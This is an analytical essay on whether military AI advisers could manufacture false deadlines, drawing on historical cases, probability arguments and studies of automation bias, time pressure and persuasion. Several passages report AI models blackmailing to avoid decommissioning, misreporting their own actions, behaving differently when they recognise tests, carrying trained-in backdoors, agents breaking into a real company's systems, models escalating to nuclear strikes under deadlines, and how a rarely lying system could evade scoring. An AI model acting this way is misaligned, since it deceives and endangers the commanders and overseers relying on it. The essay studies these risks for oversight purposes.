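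American officials disagreed in public about the remaining premises. According to Gabbard's prepared remarks of 18 March, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June 2025. Defense One (2026) reported that she left this out when she spoke and said instead that Iran was trying to recover from the damage. She explained the omission by saying that time was running long. Joe Kent, who resigned as head of the National Counterterrorism Center over the war, wrote that Iran posed "no imminent threat". CIA director John Ratcliffe called the threat immediate. His reason, according to the newsletter International Intrigue, was that CIA analysts had concluded that Iran did not intend to give up its nuclear ambitions and was negotiating to gain time. That conclusion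 may be a good reason to distrust the talks, but it is not an estimate of when a bomb would be ready.

When asked whether the intelligence agencies had found an imminent nuclear threat, Gabbard replied that only the president could determine what is imminent. Her answer had some merit, because judging a threat imminent depends on how much risk to accept as well as how much time is left, and the agencies can't decide the acceptable risk for him. But they can say whether the centrifuges are running, and her prepared remarks had come close to doing so.

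Netanyahu gave a different reason for the date. In remarks published by United with Israel, an advocacy site, he said Iran wanted to move nuclear and missile production so deep under a mountain that even American B-2 bombers could not reach it. If he was right, the window would close when the production moved, perhaps years before any bomb existed. This deadline also combines measurement and inference. Engineers can calculate how much rock a bomb penetrates and satellite images can show the digging, but the date of the move depends on Iranian plans.

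The uranium figures also remained in use after the war began. In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate hearing that the 60 percent uranium was "only weeks away" from weapons grade and far more than 90 percent of the way there. The second statement is correct if progress is measured in separative work. But Navy Times (2026) noted that much of the material was believed to be sealed in tunnels near Isfahan, where no centrifuge could enrich it.

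### The Normandy landing dates

Mixed deadlines can also be sound. In 1944 the Allied planners of the Normandy landings wanted moonlight for the airborne troops and a low tide soon after dawn, so that landing craft crews could see the German obstacles on the beaches and engineers could clear them. Low tide comes roughly 50 minutes later each day, so it falls soon after dawn for only a few days at a time. In early June the suitable days were the 5th, 6th and 7th. The tides would next be right around the 19th, near the new moon, when the nights would be dark. The planners could calculate all this months ahead.

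The tables listed the possible days, and General Dwight Eisenhower needed a weather forecast to choose among them. He had planned the landing for 5 June. Early on the 4th his chief meteorologist, James Stagg, forecast high winds and low cloud for the next day, and Eisenhower postponed the landing, although some ships had already sailed. That evening Stagg predicted a short improvement on the 6th. His forecasting teams had disagreed for days, and the forecast was the weakest premise in the plan.

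Stagg's forecast of better weather could also be checked within a day of Eisenhower's final order. The storm Stagg had predicted arrived on 5 June, so Eisenhower already had one correct prediction to go on when he confirmed the order that morning. The weather then improved as forecast, and the troops landed on 6 June in rough but manageable seas.

Eisenhower's deadline included a judgement about people. He feared that a two-week delay would give the Germans time to discover the plan, and he could not work out how likely that was from a tide table. But the available dates did not depend on what the Germans intended. Nobody can test the claim that Iran would have had a bomb within two weeks, because the attack changed what would have happened.

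Later weather partly showed what would have happened if Eisenhower had postponed the Normandy landings until the next suitable tides. A severe storm struck the Channel on 19 June and wrecked the American artificial harbour off Omaha Beach. Eisenhower could not have known this on 5 June, so he was lucky as well as careful.

### The weakest necessary premise

A mixed deadline is only as firm as its weakest necessary premise, meaning the least likely of the things that all have to be true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 90 percent chance that a country can reach its buried uranium. If it can, there is an 80 percent chance that it has working centrifuges to enrich it. If it has both, there is a 50 percent chance that its leaders will decide to build a bomb. The chance that all three are true is

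*0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36*

or 36 percent. The result can never be higher than the least likely premise, here 50 percent, and it is usually lower. Further premises, such as a working warhead, would reduce it again.

Each percentage must be the chance that a premise is true if the earlier ones are. Leaders who have decided to build a bomb are more likely to dig up their uranium, so multiplying separate estimates as if the premises were independent would give the wrong answer. Each premise must also be necessary for the conclusion. If a secret plant offered a 10 percent chance of a bomb whenever the main route failed, the total would rise from 36 to about 42 percent.

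Measuring a premise more accurately helps little when it is already likely to be true. If inspectors established that the country could reach its uranium, the combined probability would rise only from 36 to 40 percent. Learning whether the leaders had decided to build a bomb would move it to either 72 percent or zero. An adviser with one more hour should usually spend it on the leaders' intentions, even though the uranium is much easier to measure.

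A 36 percent chance that a hostile country will get a nuclear bomb may still justify drastic action. As with the parked launcher, that depends on what the leader stands to lose by acting or by waiting. To turn the 36 percent into a deadline, someone must also estimate how long each step toward a bomb would take. The shortest of those times, such as Iran's one week for enrichment, is usually the wrong one to display.

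## Whether a manufactured deadline can be detected

Staff who doubt a deadline can ask what else they should be able to see if it is genuine. If a missile will land in 20 minutes, it should be on somebody's radar soon. An enemy who has decided to attack next week may look no different today from one who hasn't. The claim that only inferred deadlines can be manufactured without detection generalises from this contrast. As a set of premises, the argument is:

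1. If a physically grounded deadline is genuine, instruments that its author need not control will show particular readings.
2. If a deadline about an enemy's intentions is genuine, people can observe little that would confirm it before it expires.
3. Acting on a deadline about intentions often destroys the evidence, because nobody then learns what would have happened otherwise.
4. Therefore, people and systems can manufacture only the inferred kind without detection.

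Detecting a manufactured deadline can mean discovering that it is false or discovering that somebody made it up on purpose. In November 1979 officers recognised NORAD's false attack within minutes, but investigators never established who or what had put it on the screens. If someone had done it deliberately, the officers would have recognised the false attack without discovering the intent behind it. The premises concern only falsehood, so even if they are true, they leave open whether anyone could prove that a deadline was made up on purpose.

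### Forging a missile track

Anyone faking an approaching missile has to get past the two-sensor check, and a single instrument that the forger can't manipulate may expose the fake.

But the premise is only that the author *need not* control the instruments. An author who does control them all can forge a missile track as easily as an account of an enemy's plans, and a system that merges the sensor data before anyone sees them comes close to having that control. An outsider might also be able to forge a track. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list spoofed sensor data among the ways an adversary could mislead a decision-support system. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, leaders should look beyond the nuclear command system, because AI in conventional platforms and sensors could give them false confidence in what they see.

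An independent instrument's reading also has to reach the right person in time. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack on American ships in the Red Sea, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy Super Hornet for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. The ship fired at two friendly jets within about a minute. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in the strike group, who saw friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming missile. Nobody had forged anything, and the correct information was available nearby, but the first aircraft was still shot down.

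Even a forger with complete control of the sensors could not hide the deception for long after the deadline. If the screen shows warheads landing at 3:32, people at the target will know by 3:33 that none has landed, whatever the president ordered in the meantime. A forger who also controlled the reports from missile defences could claim that interceptors had destroyed the warheads, but few people would believe this of an attack by hundreds of missiles. A forged track can still last long enough to obtain a decision, and after a nuclear launch the discovery would come too late to help, though the forger would find it hard to use the same trick twice.

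### Preparations that others can see

Staff can observe many of the preparations for a large attack, even though they cannot observe the intention behind them. Ground crews have to fuel and arm aircraft, trucks have to bring ammunition forward, and headquarters have to send orders. Some liquid-fuelled missiles need fuelling before launch. Staff can therefore check a warning of a large attack before its deadline expires by looking for these signs with satellites and intercepts that whoever set the deadline may not control.

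Suppose that, in the hypothetical dawn warning, the screen gives a 72 percent chance of attack, and staff look for a further sign that comes before 80 percent of attacks and appears on only 5 percent of other days. If they look properly and don't find it, the chance of attack falls to 35 percent. If a second, independent sign is missing too, it falls to 10 percent. Someone who invented a large attack out of nothing would therefore run a serious risk of exposure within hours.

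A careful person inventing a deadline would start from real events. During Able Archer in 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. A Soviet officer who wanted to convince the Politburo that an attack was coming on a particular day would have needed to invent only the exercise's purpose and the date, and everything else in his report would have passed a check.

The predicted day of an attack is especially hard to check, because preparations are better evidence that an attack is possible than of when it will come. An air force can keep armed aircraft waiting for days. Other actions need hardly any visible preparation. Solid-fuelled missiles don't have to be fuelled before launch, a cyberattack doesn't require moving vehicles, and the crew of a parked launcher can start the engine a minute before they leave.

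A system could also manufacture a deadline without stating anything false. In the dawn example, the system might have a report of an exercise that would explain both the field hospitals and the radio silence. If it left that report out, it would show the commander a 72 percent chance of attack instead of about 14 percent. Staff who checked every report on the screen would confirm them all, and would discover the omission only if they heard about the exercise from another source.

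### When acting destroys the evidence

The attack on Iran in February 2026 made President Trump's two-week claim untestable, but action sometimes exposes a false claim instead of protecting it.

The British government claimed in a September 2002 dossier that Iraqi forces could have some of their weapons of mass destruction ready for use within 45 minutes of receiving an order. This figure made the threat sound immediate, though it set no date for a British decision. The government relied on the claim to justify the invasion of March 2003, which then allowed searchers to look wherever they thought the weapons might be. More than a year after Saddam Hussein's fall, they had found none (PBS, 2004), which helped to discredit the claim.

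The two cases differ in what people were claiming. Searchers can look for weapons afterwards. Plans may leave documents and witnesses, although outsiders may have to wait years to see them. A claim about when somebody would have acted often leaves no evidence, unless a written order gives the date. Once the commander has acted, an invented date is therefore harder to detect than an invented weapon or plan.

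Evidence against a claim also has no effect unless someone uses it. United Nations inspectors searched Iraq in the months before the decision to invade. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the official review team led by Lord Butler, which reported in 2004, was "surprised" that nobody in government reassessed the intelligence when the inspectors failed to find anything.

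### Scoring deadlines that lapsed

A system used every day builds up a record of deadlines, which staff can examine together instead of one at a time. Sometimes the commander doesn't take the recommended action before the time runs out, and staff can see what follows. They learn a little about the system from one such *lapsed deadline* and can learn a lot from many.

Suppose 80 percent of an honest system's deadlines come true, compared with only 50 percent for a system that pads its deadlines, shortening or inventing them to get decisions. A deadline that lapses without the predicted event is then 2.5 times as likely with the padding system as with the honest one (50 percent against 20). If the event does happen, the ratio is 0.625 (50 against 80). If the lapses are independent, staff can multiply these ratios together as the record grows.

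Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, and it gives the average evidence from one lapse. For a system that really is padding, half of the lapses fall into each group, so the average is

*0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22*

A nat is a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms, so odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Dividing 3.0 nats by 0.22 nats per lapse gives between 13 and 14 lapses. The table shows how the odds depend on the record after 14 lapses, for a staff that initially thought padding and honesty equally likely.

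| Predicted events that did not happen, out of 14 | Odds that the system is padding |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 11 |
| 5 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 7 | 23 to 1 |
| 9 | 364 to 1 |

The result still depends on luck and on the starting odds. After 14 lapses, a padding system has about a 60 percent chance of a record bad enough to reach odds of 20 to 1, while an honest system has about a 1 percent chance. If staff initially saw only a 1 percent chance of padding, evidence of 20 to 1 would raise it to about 17 percent, and they would need an average of 34 lapses to become as confident as the other staff were after 14.

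A targeting cell that deals with dozens of moving vehicles might collect 14 lapsed deadlines in a week, but a president who receives warnings of nuclear attack will never collect that many. The method also needs deadlines that staff can clearly mark as right or wrong. They can do this for a prediction that a target will leave by 5:40, but not for a message that the window is "closing", because it gives no time.

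This answers the claim well where a system pads often and the stakes are low, but badly where the system is honest nearly all the time. Suppose a system states 200 honest deadlines and then invents one when its objectives most strongly favor a particular decision. About 40 of the honest ones will have failed anyway. If the commander ignores the invented deadline and nothing happens, it becomes the 41st failure, and nobody has a reason to single it out. If the commander acts on it, it doesn't enter the record.

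Waiting for more data would not help much either. If the system kept inventing one deadline in every 200, and none of the invented ones came true, the share of deadlines that came true would fall from 80 percent to 79.6 percent. Staff would need about 60,000 lapsed deadlines to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the system was inventing some of them. In the meantime, the system's good record would give commanders a sound reason to trust it.

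Scoring can also go wrong because commanders choose which deadlines lapse. An honest system might issue 100 deadlines, 60 with convincing evidence and 40 with thin evidence. If the predictions would come true 95 percent of the time in the first group and 57.5 percent in the second, the overall rate would be 80 percent. A sensible commander acts on the convincing cases and waits on the rest, so staff see how the predictions turn out only in the weak cases. After about 25 of those, they would, on average, reach odds of 20 to 1 that the system was padding.

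The same bias could protect a dishonest system. If it could predict which deadlines a commander would act on, it could exaggerate the urgency of only those, and its record of lapsed deadlines would show no exaggeration. A commander who waits can also change the outcome. Quietly moving aircraft out of reach instead of striking may cause the enemy to call off a planned attack, and the accurate warning would then be recorded as a failure.

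Staff could remove the bias by choosing at random which deadlines to let pass. They could do this in an exercise with deadlines involving parked trucks, but no commander would do it with warnings of an attack, where knowing whether the deadline is real matters most.

### Why error and manufacture look alike

Even perfect scoring wouldn't show why a system's deadlines are too short. Two systems might both predict that a launcher will leave in 20 minutes, when launchers of that type usually stay for an hour. One was trained on the records of a different army whose crews moved faster, while the other learned that commanders approve more strikes when they think time is short. Both would display the same deadline and receive the same score. A third explanation, also innocent, is that the designers chose to warn early because they thought missing a target was worse than hurrying a decision.

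Whether a deadline is manufactured depends on why someone states it, so being false is neither necessary nor sufficient. An officer who invents an enemy attack at dawn to get his plan approved has manufactured a deadline even if the enemy happens to attack then.

What counts as a reason is less obvious in software. An experiment described in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests how the problem could arise without any intent to deceive. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people watch through a camera and reward what looked like success. Instead of grasping the object, the arm learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people watching and so earned the reward.

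A military system trained on commanders' approval could come to give short deadlines in much the same way. If hurried commanders accept more recommendations, training would reinforce whatever hurries them. It seems right to call such a deadline manufactured, even if nothing inside the system resembles a plan, because the system gives it for its effect on decisions rather than on the basis of evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a related tendency, in which a system gives operators the answers they want, for instance by understating civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Such a system might give a shorter deadline to a commander who is keen to strike than to one who would rather wait.

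People have the same motives to manufacture a deadline, and more practice at it. The 45-minute claim in the British government's dossier on Iraqi weapons came from intelligence officers and officials, who relied on a single uncorroborated source. The Acronym Institute notes that the claim referred only to battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not explain this. According to The Independent's summary, the Butler review found that the claim should not have appeared without stating what it was believed to refer to, and that its use had led to suspicions that it was included for its "eye-catching character". Tony Blair, the prime minister, told the House of Commons that the review supported an earlier inquiry's conclusion that the government and the intelligence services had acted in good faith (Hansard, 2004).

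Blair had an obvious interest in that reading, but the two findings are compatible. Officials can believe a claim and still choose it over others for the effect it will have. An institution could even manufacture a deadline without anyone lying, if each person who passes it on drops one caveat. A commander looking at a screen has much less evidence than those inquiries, which could question witnesses and read the drafts but still left people arguing about motive.

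Software should be easier to investigate than an institution in one respect. Engineers can run the same system repeatedly on the same evidence and change only the information it receives about its audience, which nobody can do with an officer. If the deadline gets shorter when the commander seems hesitant, honest error is a poor explanation, since the enemy's plans don't depend on the commander's mood. Engineers may also be able to read the intermediate reasoning that many models write before answering. Both methods assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in service.

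### What tests of frontier models have found

By 2026 researchers had good reason to doubt that assumption. Much of the evidence in CNAS's paper concerns large language models from 2025. In one set of experiments, Anthropic placed models in a simulated company where they could read and send email. When the models learned in one scenario that they might be decommissioned and that an executive was having an affair, leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers accepted that real deployments were unlikely to combine so many cues. CNAS agrees that misbehaviour had so far been more severe in experiments than in use, but argues that failures in contrived settings still limit what developers can promise about ordinary ones.

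OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 are less dramatic but more relevant here. In conversations that resembled real use, the model sometimes invented facts or citations, or claimed to have done things it had not done, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. Such evidence could distinguish a manufactured deadline from a mistaken one, because the reasoning shows that the model had the information to answer correctly. CNAS warns that this evidence could easily disappear. If developers or government buyers penalise models for reasoning that looks deceptive, the models may learn to hide that reasoning and keep the behaviour.

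Models also increasingly recognise tests. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. A model may therefore do well in an evaluation partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

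In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and harmfully after that. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further training meant to remove it. The experiment shows that a system could state true deadlines throughout its trials and false ones later, which is the pattern that scoring handles worst. It does not show that such behaviour develops on its own, because the researchers deliberately trained it into the models.

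On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests (relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

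This is partly reassuring, because the tests caught the problem and the company cancelled the release. But OpenAI caught the model misreporting its own actions, which testers can check against a log. They have no similar record of an enemy general's thinking to check a deadline against. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intends to find the cause and use training that rewards correct behaviour, but trainers can reward an accurate deadline only if they find out which deadlines were accurate.

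The evidence does not point to a steady decline in honesty. CNAS notes that several OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved less as they became more capable, but Astra then misbehaved more. The misbehavior is also no longer confined to invented scenarios. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents that were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company.

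No model in these tests was asked how long an adversary would wait, and none of the tests involved a military system in service. CNAS finds that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make misbehaviour more or less likely. It suspects they make it more likely, because war produces situations unlike anything in training and because models have been trained on many stories about military AI turning on its operators. The first reason seems stronger. The Pentagon judged in its AI strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That general judgement may be right for many uses, but it doesn't help a commander decide whether to believe a particular deadline.

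### Whether it has already happened

As of early October 2026, no public case shows a military AI system inventing a deadline, whether to obtain a decision or by mistake. In the closest known incident, in the spring of 2026 during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information from a Chinese ship's manifest, along with classified signals intelligence and public sources. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

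Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and learned how the analyst had produced it (Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". All published accounts are based on that one CNN story and its anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment.

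The accounts mention no stated time limit. There was presumably a real one, since the ship would eventually reach port, and staff could have calculated it from the ship's position and speed. But even with the correct arrival time, they might have boarded the ship for no reason. The false premise was about the ship's cargo, which officials could check against the manifest. Boarding would also have exposed the mistake, but it would have caused a confrontation with China.

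Nothing in the accounts suggests that the chatbot was trying to bring about a boarding. They describe a "hallucination", a confident statement that a model has made up, and one source said it was not the only such case in the intelligence community. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that it is unclear whether the analyst knew about the error before the report went out. If the analyst did know, a person would have manufactured the emergency with a chatbot's help, but the officers preparing to board would have read the same report either way.

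Other known failures are less relevant. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* concerns a missed note that one of the targets was a school, which is a case of overlooked information rather than false urgency.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that a manufactured deadline has never occurred, because the records are secret and a successful one would look like a correct warning that a commander had wisely acted on. But the lack of a case isn't evidence that one has occurred, either. A claim that no record could contradict deserves equal suspicion whether it appears in a warning about AI or on a commander's screen.

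### The version of the claim that survives

The original claim is wrong about physical deadlines, because a forger who controls the sensors needs to fool a president for only half an hour. It is also too broad about inferred deadlines, because staff would look for preparations for an entirely invented attack and find none. A defensible version is that a false physical deadline is exposed by the time it expires, while a false inferred deadline may never be. Someone faking an inferred deadline is most likely to escape detection by starting from real activity, inventing only its purpose or date, and getting the commander to act before the deadline passes.

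That difference is one of degree, and it depends on who else can see the evidence. A physical deadline that reaches the commander through a single system, with no separate view of the sensors, is easier to fake for long enough to affect the decision than an invasion warning that three allied governments can check with their own satellites. Staff may prove that either kind of deadline was false and still not know whether anyone meant to deceive them.

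## How people and AI advisers respond to warnings and deadlines

Whether a commander would act on an invented deadline depends partly on how much the commander trusts the system that produced it. The Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns of *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a computer's output without question. The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003, with about a minute to decide, may be an example. This bias would lead commanders to act on false deadlines. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is to give up on a system too soon, which would lead commanders to ignore real deadlines.

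### A warning that contradicts the evidence

*AI-nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes its author's undergraduate thesis, which tested automation bias in simulated nuclear crises. The 113 participants each read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 105 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

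Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data but which the author controlled. The third, a control group, had no AI. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so those with the AI could judge how reliable it was. The AI did well every time for one group, but for the other it failed once by rating an obviously low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

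In the fifth crisis the indicators looked low-risk, but the AI gave a 67 percent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable, 31.4 percent (11 of 35) launched one, compared with 8.8 percent (3 of 34) of those without an AI and 9.1 percent (4 of 44) of those who had seen it fail. With groups this small, the reliable AI could plausibly have raised the launch rate by anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

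Participants could see every indicator behind the AI's supposed assessment, and many still followed it. In a headquarters, where a system might draw on thousands of reports that nobody has time to read, officers would have a better reason to defer to the system.

A single failure removed the effect, which is a stronger reaction than the AI's record alone justifies. A standard rule for estimating success rates from a few trials gives an AI that was right four times out of four an 83 percent chance of being right next time, and one that was right three times out of four a 67 percent chance. But the failure had been a false alarm much like the one in the test, so participants had evidence of that specific kind of error. An officer who has seen a system misidentify a truck may not conclude that it also exaggerates warnings of attack.

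The thesis has serious limits. About two thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and the result depends on one test crisis. No group received the same advice from a human, so the participants may have deferred to the AI just as people often defer to a human adviser with a good record. Everyone had the same 105 seconds, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure made people more trusting. The AI also stated a probability rather than a deadline.

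The author thinks the effect could be smaller in a real crisis, because leaders may pay closer attention and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than survey participants. It could also be larger, because leaders would be under more stress and might have years of good experience with the system instead of four trials.

Two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, took the same test ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation left out the AI's warning and described the indicators themselves as high-risk.

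Both models are old now, but the result should worry any staff that uses one model to check another's warning. If the checking model was given the warning, its agreement may be no more independent than a radar echo that software has labelled to match a satellite report.

### What a visible countdown does

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether people rely more on AI when time is short. Paid online participants solved logic puzzles in which they used a list of symptoms and rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent. *Over-reliance* meant giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

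In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers on the screen. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, over-reliance was 51 percent without timers and 56 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people either timers for a whole 20-minute session or no timers.

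| When the AI gave advice | Accuracy, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Over-reliance, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | Not applicable |
| Before the person answered | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| After the person answered | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

An inferior medicine counted as half right. When the advice came first, over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Swaroop and colleagues describe the rise as marginal when people answered before seeing the advice and could then revise. Over-reliance didn't rise in another group, which received a random mixture of advice before answering, advice after answering and no advice.

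People with timers copied more of the AI's mistakes, but they still scored far better than people who had timers and no AI advice, because the AI was usually right. A commander can't assume that a system that predicts an enemy's intentions is also usually right, since its success rate may be unknown.

Both groups had 20 minutes. The timers showed how much of the session remained and counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. At zero the digits turned red and the count went negative, but participants could carry on without penalty. When the advice came first, the display alone still seems to have nearly halved the time people spent on each puzzle and made them copy more errors. The countdown is fairly close to a manufactured deadline.

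Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues that suggest the opposite. People first answered alone and then saw the AI's recommendation, and cutting the time they had to revise usually made them rely on the AI less. Hurried people may stick with whichever answer they have first, whether it is the AI's or their own, which would explain both results.

The European Leadership Network, a think tank, held a workshop on bias in nuclear decisions that used a prototype crisis simulation. Its summary, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* (2026), reports that participants trusted the AI when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it didn't, and that confident speakers often influenced the outcome more than the data did.

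A workshop can only suggest such a pattern, and the pattern doesn't obviously fit the thesis, where people followed an AI against the evidence in front of them. But most of those people had no expertise and probably no settled view about North Korea. If commanders do trust selectively, an invented deadline would be most persuasive to those who already want to act, and a true warning might not persuade those who don't.

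None of these studies tested a group of serving officers. The Army War College exercise in which players took half an hour to notice that an AI plan ignored resource limits resembled a real headquarters more closely. However, it had no comparison group and did not vary the time available.

### When the adviser has a deadline too

A staff that asks an AI system for options will normally tell it how much time is left. Simulations by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, suggest that this information can drastically change the answer. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers.

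The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the models knew the deadlines.

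GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines. With deadlines, its median peak on the scale rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning before doing so). King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) calls this the "deadline effect".

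Claude did the reverse, winning all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with deadlines. Its median peak stayed around 850 in both. Staff who know how one model responds to a deadline could therefore be quite wrong about another.

In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19 it chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing its opponent's habit of not following through on threats. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and this rule turned the strikes into all-out war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, and only Gemini ever chose one deliberately. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 had written that time pressure might bias its assessments towards the worst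 case, but it still chose the strikes.

If a military adviser behaved like GPT-5.2, a false deadline would both hurry the commander and push the adviser towards more drastic options. The commander could easily take a drastic recommendation as separate evidence that the situation was urgent, when it came from the same unchecked deadline. Some change in the advice would be reasonable, since a good human adviser also drops the slow options when there is no time for them.

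Simulated play is weak evidence about real command, though, and there were few games. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances, a split at least as uneven as none out of four and six out of eight would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, so Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario.

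| Scenario | Why time is short | Limit | GPT-5.2's peak | GPT-5.2's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource race | Mining permits expire | 15 turns | 450–725 | 2 of 2 |
| Standoff | The opponent gets stronger each day | 12 turns | 850–950 | 2 of 2 |
| Regime survival | The opponent is preparing a coup | 20 turns | 725–1,000 | 1 of 2 |
| First strike | Intelligence reports an imminent nuclear attack | 15 turns | 950–1,000 | 1 of 2 |

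Some of the prompts strongly encouraged escalation. The first-strike prompt, for example, told the models that failing to act pre-emptively meant "certain destruction". The rules also favoured escalation, because the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Since the game ended there, a losing model had little reason not to gamble. That may be good play in a game, but a real commander has to deal with the consequences afterwards.

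Another problem is that the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above firing several tactical nuclear weapons, so a higher peak doesn't always mean more nuclear use. The models also played leaders rather than advisers, whose recommendations a human can refuse.

No humans played Payne's games for comparison. He cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. They found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

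Payne recommends that developers test models with and without time pressure, because a model that looks restrained in one condition may not be in the other. This recommendation is more modest than his most dramatic results, and even a handful of games is enough to support it, whether or not the results apply to real wars.

### An adviser that argues its case

A system that can hold a conversation could argue for its deadline when a commander hesitates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive such systems are, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages about it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

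On a 100-point scale, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among participants who were initially opposed, 48 percent ended up in favour after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

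The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making false claims.

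It isn't clear how these results apply to someone with only a few minutes to decide. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a commander in a hurry could check hardly any of them. But the commander might not read them either, and then much of the AI's advantage could disappear. The AI's influence on opinions did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but the commander's deadline would have passed long before then.

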